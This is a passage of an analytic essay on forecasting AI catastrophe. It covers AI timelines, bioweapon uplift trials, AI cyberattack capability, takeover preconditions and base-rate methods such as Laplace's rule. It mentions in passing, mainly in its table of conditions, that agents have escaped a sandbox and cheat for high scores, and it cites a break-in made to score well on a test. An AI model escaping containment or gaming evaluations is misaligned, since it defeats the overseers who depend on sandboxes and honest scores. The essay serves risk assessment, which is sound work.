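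Suppose that, at the pace before October 2025, AI research would have taken 15 years to produce some dangerous capability. A constant speed-up of 2 would cut that to 7.5 years. METR's range runs from 1.3, which would give 11.5 years, to 3, which would give 5. Uncertainty about the speed-up can therefore shift a forecast by 6.5 years, even if the feedback never gets any stronger. But METR measured one company's progress on well-specified tasks, and nobody knows whether the same multiplier applies to judgement.

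If the speed-up keeps growing, the wait will be even shorter. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent this, which fits Christiano's expectation of rapid progress, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. In *Iron Makes Iron* (Hyperdimensional, 2026), Dean Ball of OpenAI objects that the debate confuses using AI to improve AI, a long-standing practice, with letting AI control the development of its successors. He thinks giving AI that control would be a bad idea anywhere. The distinction is sensible for lawmakers, but using AI to improve AI could still make it technically possible to hand over control much sooner.

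### Dates that depend on the definition

The METR study had its clearest effect on the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, assuming no large deliberate slowdown. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

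Three months earlier, even in their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up as large as the 1.7 times they now attribute to AI was less than 4%. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. A three-year move prompted largely by one heavily redacted study suggests that the new date is fragile too. The group had also admitted in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), that extrapolating from time horizons had "huge weaknesses". One was that nobody knew what horizon, if any, would correspond to full automation of coding. Zvi, who is hardly a sceptic, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

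The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast a more demanding event and gave a date more than 20 years later. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. On the condition that this happens, the median year was 2050.

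The 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, and the panel's median estimate of that is 80%. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40% (0.8 × 50%). It reaches about 60% by 2065, so the overall median year is between 2050 and 2065. Multiplying medians is only approximate, but it shows that "AGI by 2050" overstates the typical expert's confidence.

| Forecast | What has to exist | Date |
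|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers | Probably 2027, with no substantial slowdown |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The "first general AI system" | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Affordable AI that beats top professionals in all desk-based occupations | 2050, if before 2100 |
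| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

The first date is the group's prediction, and the others are medians. Metaculus is a website where volunteers make forecasts, and AI Impacts surveys AI researchers. The two AI Impacts dates best show how much the definition matters, because they come from the same survey of AI researchers. Asking about all occupations instead of all tasks moves the date by 69 years, even though both questions are about what machines could do, not whether employers would use them. According to Sarma and colleagues, rewording a question without changing the definition can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, which is at least as large as the gap between "five years" and "fifteen".

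The same experts also expected slow progress on METR's tasks, where the definition is fixed, so definitions do not explain everything. The median expert gave even odds that a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. When the survey opened in April 2026, the best model's horizon was 1.5 hours, 2.4 doublings short of eight. Those doublings would take ten months at four months each or 17 months at seven months each, so either trend would reach eight hours in 2027. Superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, said 2028.

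The panel's forecast for the end of 2026 has already proved cautious. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours by then, but before the survey closed, Mythos Preview had already reached 3.1 hours. Optimists have underestimated AI progress too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes how a forecaster revised a median prediction of 24 hours for the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026 after Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026. Forecasters have underestimated progress on tests like these more often than they have overestimated it, which is a reason to move the panel's date earlier. But the panel was asked about every desk job, so strong results on coding tests are little help in deciding how much earlier the date should be.

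Some forecasts have also overestimated the pace of progress. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress on the measures in *AI 2027* was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and by July they had raised that estimate to about 75%. They now think AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of the scenario. Both results can be right because the 75% estimate covers a range of published measures, while the five-month estimate covers the speed of research at a single company.

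### How much of the gap this explains

Among people who fear an AI takeover, disagreement about the speed of AI progress could account for the whole difference between a five-year and a fifteen-year forecast. Lifland and colleagues expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027, while Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038. Part of that gap comes from defining the milestone differently. But even with a single definition, forecasts could easily differ by ten years because of uncertainty about feedback effects in AI development and about how well test performance carries over to real work.

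The speed of capability growth explains much less of the disagreement about AI-assisted attacks, which could come long before AGI. It hardly matters in disputes with people who expect powerful AI soon but think people will keep control of it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 57.5% of experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

Forecasters can disagree about when superhuman AI will arrive and about how dangerous it would be. As a hypothetical example, suppose two forecasters agree that superhuman AI, if it exists by the end of 2029, would have a 30% chance of killing a million people by the end of 2031. The first puts the chance that it will exist by the end of 2029 at 60%, and the second at 10%. Their forecasts of mass deaths by this route are therefore 18% and 3%. A third forecaster shares the first's early timeline but thinks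 superhuman AI would have only a 3% chance of killing that many people, so her forecast is 1.8%, the lowest of the three.

Public statements about AI risk often conflate several dates. Zvi distinguishes when a new capability appears, when it has a physical effect, when people can no longer change course, when a takeover becomes visible, and when everyone dies. After the METR study, Lifland wrote that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Zvi quotes an OpenAI employee who observed that some people use phrases like that as a euphemism for extinction, while others mean a gradual loss of influence.

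## How AI capability could turn into deaths

A forecaster who knew exactly when AI systems would become superhuman would still have to estimate whether people would die as a result, and how soon. Christiano expects the delay to be short. Narayanan and Kapoor see many obstacles between a capable system and a large effect on the world. The routes to mass deaths are easier to assess separately, because an epidemic, a failed power grid and a takeover each need different things to go wrong.

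An attack or a takeover can kill people only if five conditions hold at once. An AI system must be able to do the dangerous work or help with it. The attacker must have access to that system, or the system must have access to its target. A person must want to cause the harm, or a system must have goals that lead to it. Someone or something must carry out the physical steps, and the defences must fail. The table gives a rough judgement of how far each condition held in November 2026 for an event that kills thousands of people.

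| Condition | Biological weapons | Attacks on infrastructure | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Partly: good advice on screen, little measured benefit in a laboratory | Partly: complete attacks on small, undefended test networks | No |
| Access | Partly: the leading models have safeguards, which attackers may get round | Partly: many real networks have weak security | Partly: agents have escaped a sandbox |
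| Intent or misaligned goal | Yes, but rarely in people with the skills | Yes for theft and sabotage, rarely for mass killing | Partly: agents cheat for high scores, but none is known to have attempted a takeover |
| Physical execution | Only by a few skilled people | Partly: software already controls some of the machinery | No, except through people or armies' weapons |
| Failed defence | Unknown | Often for data, seldom for safety equipment | No: people have regained control each time |

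Armies' AI-directed weapons are not in the table because they already meet all five conditions on a small scale.

### Biological weapons

Biological weapons are very rare, but they worry forecasters because a disease can keep spreading after the attacker has stopped. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes David Manheim, who founded a non-profit that studies such risks, as saying that most people do not want to commit terrorism. The few who do rarely have the expertise and resources to make a biological weapon. Amodei worries that AI could supply the expertise. He expects that if many people would kill millions given an easy way to do it, one of them eventually will.

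Whether AI makes it easy to cause deaths depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system's help than without it. Uplift is large on computer-based biology tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study of eight sets of these tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about why laboratory experiments go wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on parts of the test and novices with AI scored 28%. The latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. The novices scored only about half as high as these models, which is a reason not to treat a model's test score as a measure of its user's ability.

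### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run in the summer of 2025, of whether the advantage carries over to physical work. The trial recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

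Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was not known to cause disease. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, against five people without it (6.6%). A difference of one person does not show that AI made people worse at the tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the much lower rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, so it could easily have missed a real benefit.

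After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have moderately reduced the success rate or more than doubled it. The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, takes the main result as some assurance that there was no large effect. That seems about right for novices using mid-2025 models.

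Whether the result still holds depends on why the novices failed. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that they needed to see the work done. If so, better chatbot advice will help only a little. But in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans analyze the participants' chats and report that the models often gave wrong advice, and that 2026 models are more accurate. If wrong advice was the main obstacle, that obstacle could shrink with every new model.

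Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest kind of biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection. The two articles are not independent, since both come from SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit that developed the virology test, and Mak worked on both. A repeat of the trial with 2026 models would be better evidence than either article, but nobody appears to have published one.

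The trial was easier than a real attack because participants did not have to find a laboratory, obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. It was also harder in some ways, since they had only eight weeks and could not ask anyone for help. In a post for METR, one of the trial's senior authors stresses that it tested a single scenario, in which a novice uses AI to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. Whether AI helps expert teams design new weapons is a separate question, and much harder to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

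### From a laboratory skill to a yearly risk

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters about the risk of human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk of one in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants did not expect AI to do so until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

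If the annual risk stays constant, 0.3% a year comes to 1.5% over five years and 4.4% over fifteen, while 1.5% a year comes to 7.3% and 20.3%. Someone could start one of these epidemics without AI's help, so the increase of 1.2 percentage points a year is a better guide to AI's share.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 superforecasters and experts after o3 had met the condition, and the median estimate of the annual risk was still 0.3%, not 1.5%. Their definition was also slightly broader, since it included outbreaks that do a trillion dollars of damage. The two surveys didn't have all the same respondents, so they are not a clean comparison. But forecasters may also have decided that the test was less important once a model had passed it, so a forecast that depends on a test score can go out of date as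 soon as a model reaches that score.

The same forecasters had expected 27% of the novices with AI to complete the core tasks in Hong's trial, and 12% of those without it. The virologists made the least accurate forecasts. Of the 65 forecasters who re-estimated the annual risk after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to estimate the risk of an outbreak if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people with AI succeeded and only 5% of people without it. Their median estimate was 0.7%, which implies that a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would only roughly double the risk. That makes sense if skill is one of several things an attacker needs, and if some outbreaks would start in other ways. The forecasters thought such a result was a long way off, and expected 7%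 of people with AI to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a more alarming estimate, which covers only lone attackers. It models what would happen if AI enabled an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a pathogen as complex as influenza and plan an attack with it. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing the deaths by the added risk gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

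Even a 1% annual risk of an epidemic adds up to only 4.9% over five years and 14% over fifteen, so an epidemic could come many years after the capability appears.

### Safeguards against biological attacks

The experts thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. Their median estimate of the annual risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against attempts to bypass their safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

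The United States has only part of that second safeguard. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that a White House policy of 5 November 2026 requires federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen every order above a minimum length. The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals without federal research money. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money, but it takes time to turn research funding into a working defence.

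AI companies have to choose a model's safeguards before good evidence is available. The trial occupied four people full-time for more than a year, while companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training make biological weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

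In a small trial described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection instead tested whether its Beam model gave novices more help than a rival model, Kimi K3, in planning how to reconstruct a virus that could serve as a weapon. The participants wrote plans and did no laboratory work. The comparison helps judge how much risk one more model adds, but it would show no added risk if both models were equally dangerous.

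If a trial gives a bad result, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers, but not on copies that people have already downloaded. For downloadable models, even a few months' delay between release and a proper trial could therefore matter a great deal.

### Power, water and hospitals

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI systems can hack. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the cyber tasks they could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, for tasks the systems complete 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. As with METR's time horizons, the test had too few long tasks to measure the newest models well.

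AISI also tests whether a model can complete an entire attack on a simulated network. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in six of ten attempts. In three of ten attempts, it completed another simulation that no model had completed before. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes that simulation as an attack on an industrial control system.

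These results show that AI can carry out long attacks on badly protected networks. They are weaker evidence that it could attack a real power company, because the networks were small, nobody was defending them and the model already had access when it started. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the top level of cyber risk in its safety framework, and restricted access to the model's full hacking abilities.

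Cyberattacks have so far caused large financial losses but few confirmed deaths, mainly because attackers usually gain little from killing people. Criminals usually want a ransom, and deaths bring more police attention without bringing in more money. Spies want information and prefer to stay hidden. The motive for the Hugging Face break-in was to score well on a test.

Disabling a computer also usually isn't enough to kill someone. Power stations and chemical plants have mechanical safety devices, and their staff can often run equipment by hand. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours, partly by going to substations and operating the switches themselves. Hospitals have generators and paper records, and can send patients elsewhere.

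Some deaths are also hard to trace to an attack. In 2024 criminals hacked Synnovis, a company that processes blood tests for London hospitals. King's College Hospital later said that a long wait for a test result was one of several factors in a patient's death. If an attack delays treatment for thousands of people, a few may die because of the delay, and doctors may be unable to tell which ones.

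Deaths would increase most if attackers wanted to kill people or targeted safety equipment. In 2017 hackers got into the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, but the plant shut down and nobody died. Larger attacks would also be more dangerous, because emergency plans usually assume that help is available nearby. If an attack disrupted a hundred hospitals in the same region, they could not all send their patients to neighbouring hospitals. A power cut that lasts for weeks in a very cold winter could kill thousands of people, although one of several hours is usually an inconvenience.

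AI is most likely to increase the scale of cyberattacks. Skilled hackers are scarce, so a group that wants to attack many places at once soon runs out of people. Hundreds of capable AI agents would remove that limit. Defenders can also use agents to find and fix weaknesses first, but a water company may take months to install a fix that an agent wrote in an hour.

Infrastructure could also fail because of an AI system's mistake, in which case the condition about intent would not apply. Slow adoption in dangerous settings would limit this risk, and most accidents would affect only a single site. But a flaw in one widely used model could make many sites fail in the same way at the same time.

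### AI-directed weapons and takeover

Armies could already kill many more people with the targeting software they have. How many people die this way in the next five years depends mostly on politics: how many AI-directed weapons armies buy, how much they let the software decide, and whether there is a war.

Takeover is the hardest route to complete. AI systems would need to be able to overpower governments, and nobody has shown that they can. They would also need goals that lead them to try, and no agent is known to have sought lasting power over people. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an agent has started a biological weapons project by itself, obtained materials for one, or run unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous pathogen.

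Acting in the physical world is another obstacle for a hostile AI system, but armies and companies may remove it for their own reasons by building autonomous weapons and robot factories that the system would otherwise have to build itself. The system could also use the other routes, by persuading people to make a pathogen or by disabling a power grid.

Christiano and his critics disagree most about how these conditions are connected. Christiano thinks a sufficiently capable system could meet the other conditions by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor treat access, physical resources and defences as obstacles that more intelligence alone does not remove. If Christiano is right, deaths could follow soon after the capability arrives, but if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, they could take decades to follow, and the catastrophe might never happen.

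### Multiplying the conditions

In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera calculates that a seven-step attack succeeds less than 1% of the time if each step has a 50% chance of working. Help with one or two steps does not raise the odds much.

But if the attacker gets two independent tries at each step, the chance of passing it rises to 75%, and the chance of completing all seven rises to 13%. Repetition helps only up to a point. The novices in Hong's trial could try each task as often as they liked for eight weeks, and only about one in 17 completed the core sequence.

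The same method works for the five conditions. Suppose a forecaster wants the chance that, within five years, someone uses AI to start an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. She makes these estimates, which are invented for illustration:

- Capability: 80% that an AI system can give the necessary help.
- Access: 70% that a potential attacker can use it.
- Intent: 50% that someone with access seriously tries.
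- Physical execution: 10% that the attempt produces a working weapon.
- Failed defence: 30% that screening, policing and public health do not stop it in time.

If the conditions are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.84%. If a new trial persuaded her that physical execution is much easier than she thought, and she raised its probability from 10% to 40%, the total would also rise fourfold, to 3.4%. Becoming certain about capability would raise the total only to 1.05%, because she already put it at 80%. So another high score on a biology test should change her forecast much less than a laboratory trial in which most novices succeed.

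However, the conditions are probably not independent, because fast AI progress could make systems more capable, put them in more people's hands and overwhelm the defences at the same time. To see how much this matters, suppose the forecaster thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely and gives different estimates for each, with the same averages as before.

| Condition | Average | Fast progress | Slow progress |
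|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 80% | 100% | 60% |
| Access | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| Intent | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Physical execution | 10% | 18% | 2% |
| Failed defence | 30% | 45% | 15% |
| All five together | 0.84% | 4.4% | 0.04% |

The overall chance is now halfway between 4.4% and 0.04%, or 2.2%, which is 2.6 times the figure she got by multiplying the averages. That method gives too low a figure because it ignores that the conditions tend to occur together. She can avoid the mistake by estimating how likely each condition is if all the earlier ones hold.

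Links can also lower the overall chance. Fast progress might frighten governments into building better defences, while slow progress leaves them complacent. Swapping the two defence figures, so that defences fail 15% of the time with fast progress and 45% with slow, lowers the overall chance to 0.78%. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every average in the table and still differ by a factor of nearly three, because one expects fast progress to make defences more likely to fail and the other expects it to make them less likely to fail.

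## What past disasters can say about an event that has not happened

People usually estimate the chance that an attack is attempted or that a defence fails from the record of similar events. Insurers, for example, price a driver's policy from the accident rate of similar drivers. Those drivers are the reference class, and their accident rate is the base rate. Using drivers of the same age as the reference class, instead of drivers in the same city, changes the price a little.

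The choice of reference class matters much more for rarer events. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, quotes the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on whether Greece would leave the euro in 2015. No country had ever left, but Tetlock thought a forecaster could still treat the case as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Christiano thinks no class fits an AI takeover. Several classes could fit smaller AI disasters.

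### Industrial disasters

On the night of 2 December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked poisonous gas into the city. The state government counted about 3,800 deaths, and other estimates exceed 15,000. In a deadly AI accident, a company might similarly lose control of something dangerous and unintentionally kill thousands of people.

At least eight industrial disasters since 1900 have killed more than 1,000 people each. They are the mine explosions at Courrières in France (1906) and Benxi in China (1942), the explosion of a munitions ship in Halifax, Canada (1917), the dam disasters at Vajont in Italy (1963), Banqiao in China (1975) and Machchhu in India (1979), Bhopal, and the collapse of the Rana Plaza garment factory in Bangladesh (2013). The list is probably incomplete. Eight in 127 years implies about a 6.3% chance of at least one such disaster in a given year, 28% over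 five years and 62% over fifteen.

Those figures cover all industry worldwide. If an AI system's decision were a necessary cause of one such disaster in ten, the chances would fall to about 3% and 9%. But that share is a guess, and the result depends almost entirely on it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about slow adoption in dangerous settings, the true share is far lower today and will rise gradually.

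The eight disasters are also a poor guide to higher death thresholds. None came near a million deaths, and each began at a single site, whereas one AI model can run at thousands of sites at once.

### How soon a new technology kills many people

Another approach is to measure how long earlier technologies took to kill at least 50 people in one event.

| Technology | Introduced | First event with at least 50 deaths | Wait |
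|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger railways | 1830, Liverpool to Manchester | 1842, derailment near Versailles | 12 years |
| Aeroplanes, in war | 1903 | 1916, French air raid on Karlsruhe | 13 years |
| Aeroplanes, by accident | 1903 | 1938, crash at an air show in Bogotá | 35 years |
| Nuclear fission | 1938, discovery | 1945, Hiroshima | 7 years |
| Boeing 737 MAX flight-control software | 2017 | 2018, Lion Air crash | 1 year |

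Some of these waits may be too long, because the table could be missing an obscure earlier disaster. The median wait is 12 years, which would put the first such AI disaster in 2034 if we count from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. If we count from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, AI has already gone without such a disaster for twice as long as any technology in the table.

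The table includes only technologies that killed many people at once, and leaves out others such as the telephone and the sewing machine, so its median is too short for a technology picked at random. A more useful pattern is that deliberate killing came sooner than accidents. Aeroplanes took 13 years to kill 50 people in war and 35 to do it by accident. Nuclear power stations have supplied electricity since 1954. The worst accident at one, at Chernobyl in 1986, killed about 30 people in the first few months, although later cancer deaths may number in the thousands. If AI is similar, its use by armies will pass the 50-death threshold before its use by hospitals or power companies does.

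### Bioterrorism and war

Biological attacks by terrorists have killed very few people. A religious sect in Oregon gave 751 people salmonella in 1984, and none of them died. In the early 1990s the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which had trained scientists and plenty of money, tried anthrax and botulinum toxin without killing anyone. It then switched to nerve gas and killed at least 13 people on the Tokyo subway. Anthrax sent through the American post in 2001 killed five people. An accidental leak from a Soviet military laboratory in 1979 killed more than 60, more than all these biological attacks combined.

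On this record, a biological attack that kills thousands is very unlikely in any given year. Past attacks are least comparable to AI-assisted ones in the skill available to the attackers, because they failed partly for lack of skill, which AI might supply. Aum's failure suggests that expert advice is not always enough, since the sect already had scientists. But it used agents that don't spread from person to person, so we can't infer much from its record about how many people a contagious disease would kill.

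Wars are far more common. A standard data set lists 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 with at least 1,000 battle deaths each, roughly one every two years. At that rate, the chance of at least one new war in the next five years is over 90%. War is also the only class considered so far with events that killed more than a million people. This record suggests an early date for mass deaths in which AI-directed weapons play some part.

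Armies have killed millions of people without AI, so forecasters cannot use the frequency of wars to estimate how many deaths AI will cause in a future war. Wars between states are also a poor model for an AI takeover, because both sides in a war depend on people who can tire of fighting and make peace.

### Earlier predictions of doom

Sceptics often prefer a different reference class, predictions of disaster that failed. In 1968, for example, the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow warned that unless governments limited nuclear arms, some of the bombs would certainly go off within ten years.

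Snow's warning was a conditional forecast, and in 1963 the nuclear powers that had done most of the testing signed a treaty banning most tests. Whether that met his condition is debatable, but a warning can look foolish afterwards because people acted on it. Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so any list of such predictions contains only failures, however large the risk was.

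People also tend to remember false alarms, while they remember correct warnings only as part of the disasters that followed. In 1982 the journalist Rajkumar Keswani published articles warning that the Bhopal plant endangered the city. He knew the plant's safety problems in detail, and that kind of knowledge is a better reason to listen to someone than a general fear of technology.

The failed predictions are a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure of a date, but they are much weaker evidence against a probability like Hinton's 10%.

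### Estimating from zero events

No AI system has killed a million people in one event. Dividing zero events by the number of years observed gives an annual risk of 0%, which is absurd after only a few years. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a better method, the rule of succession.

Laplace assumed that the event has some fixed but unknown chance of happening each year, and that before any evidence every value from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. Each year without the event makes the high values less plausible. After *n* such years, the chance of the event in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2), so the chance of avoiding it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The following year's chance of avoiding it is (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3), and so on. When we multiply these fractions together, nearly everything cancels, and the chance of at least one event in the next *m* years is:

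P = *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

Counting from the Dartmouth workshop gives *n* = 70, and the chance is then 5/76, or 6.6%, over five years and 15/86, or 17%, over fifteen. Counting from ChatGPT gives *n* = 4, and the chances rise to 5/10, or 50%, and 15/20, or 75%. The whole gap comes from the choice of starting year, since both calculations use the same evidence that the event has not happened.

Neither 1956 nor 2022 is clearly the right year to start counting from. AI in 1956 could not have killed a million people, so the early years without a disaster are weak evidence that the risk is low today. Starting in 2022 avoids that problem but leaves almost no data, so the estimate depends mostly on Laplace's starting assumption. That assumption implies a 50% chance of the event in the first year, and few people in 2022 would have put the chance that high.

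Tom Davidson corrected this assumption for a different event, the arrival of AGI, in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost. Laplace's rule, counted from 1956, gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson replaced the rule's 50% chance in the first year with much smaller chances, based on past technologies and common sense. This lowered the central estimate to 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

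If the chance in the first year is 1/*X*, the corrected formula is *m* / (*n* + *m* + *X* − 1). Applying it to a million deaths caused by AI shows how much of the gap came from Laplace's starting assumption.

| Chance in the first year | Counted from | Next five years | Next fifteen years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1956 | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 2022 | 50% | 75% |
| 1 in 10 | 1956 | 6.0% | 16% |
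| 1 in 10 | 2022 | 28% | 54% |
| 1 in 100 | 1956 | 2.9% | 8.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 2022 | 4.6% | 13% |

If the forecaster sets the first-year chance at 1 in 100, the starting year matters much less. But the forecaster then has to justify that figure, and four years without a disaster are only weak evidence for 1 in 100 over 1 in 10.

A smaller problem is that the answer from Laplace's rule depends on the unit of time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists who have seen no earthquake for ten years. One counts a single decade and gets a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other counts ten years and gets 48%. Sevilla and Erdil's corrected rule is *t* / (*T* + *t*), where *T* is the time already observed and *t* is the time ahead. It gives 50% whatever the unit. For the ChatGPT example it gives 56% over five years, slightly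 more than Laplace's rule. They warn that the corrected rule does especially badly when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

Biological attacks show how inaccurate Laplace's rule can be. In the 42 years since the Oregon attack, no terrorist has started an epidemic that killed 100,000 people. Based on that record, the rule gives a 10% chance of one in the next five years. That is about seven times the chance implied by the median expert's estimate of 0.3% a year, even though the expert's estimate covers accidents as well as attacks.

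All these versions also assume that the risk per year has stayed the same, although AI systems have become far more capable. Davidson partly allowed for this by counting growth in research effort or computing power instead of calendar years. His central estimate was 4% when he counted only years, 8% when he counted only researchers' time, and 15% when he counted only computing power. This adjustment makes sense for an invention that people are trying to produce, but less clearly for deaths, because defences may improve along with the systems.

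### When one event outweighs the rest

With no large incident to study, a forecaster might try to learn from the many small ones. This approach works for some quantities, such as height. The tallest of 1,000 adults adds almost nothing to their combined height, so a sample of ordinary people gives a good estimate of the total.

Deaths in disasters follow a heavy-tailed distribution, which means that rare, enormous events account for much of the total. By the lower official figures, the 1975 Banqiao dam failure killed about 26,000 people, roughly twice as many as the other seven industrial disasters combined. In 1974, the worst disaster on the same list would have been Vajont, which killed about 2,000 people. Banqiao killed 13 times as many the next year. The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson found the same pattern in deaths from human violence between 1820 and 1950, from murders to wars.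 The two world wars caused about 60% of them.

In a common model, the chance that an incident kills more than *x* people is 1/*x*^*a*. If *a* is 1, incidents ten times as large are ten times as rare. Even with a perfect record of 100 fatal incidents, chance variation would leave *a* uncertain, somewhere between about 0.8 and 1.2. At 0.8, one incident in 63,000 kills more than a million people. At 1.2, one in 16 million does, which makes such incidents about 250 times as rare. Both figures also assume that the largest incidents have the same sort of causes as the small ones. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal doubts that a trend line for AI deaths would help, because it would describe current AI instead of the future systems that people fear.

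There is reason to expect the worst cyberattacks to have different causes from ordinary ones. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models two types of attacker. Those who want money mostly avoid the shared systems that everyone depends on, while those who want destruction target them. If one attack in 1,000 is destructive, the worst thousandth of losses consists entirely of destructive attacks, whatever happens in the other 999. More data on ransom attacks would not help estimate those losses, because ransom attackers are not trying to cause a catastrophe. The result comes from a simplified model of finance, but it fits the record of real cyberattacks, which have been costly but seldom deadly.

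A falling rate of incidents can therefore be misleading. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, finds signs that incidents are becoming rarer per use while the largest possible loss from one is growing. Insurers normally protect themselves by selling many policies, but this doesn't work if one loss can exceed all the others combined.

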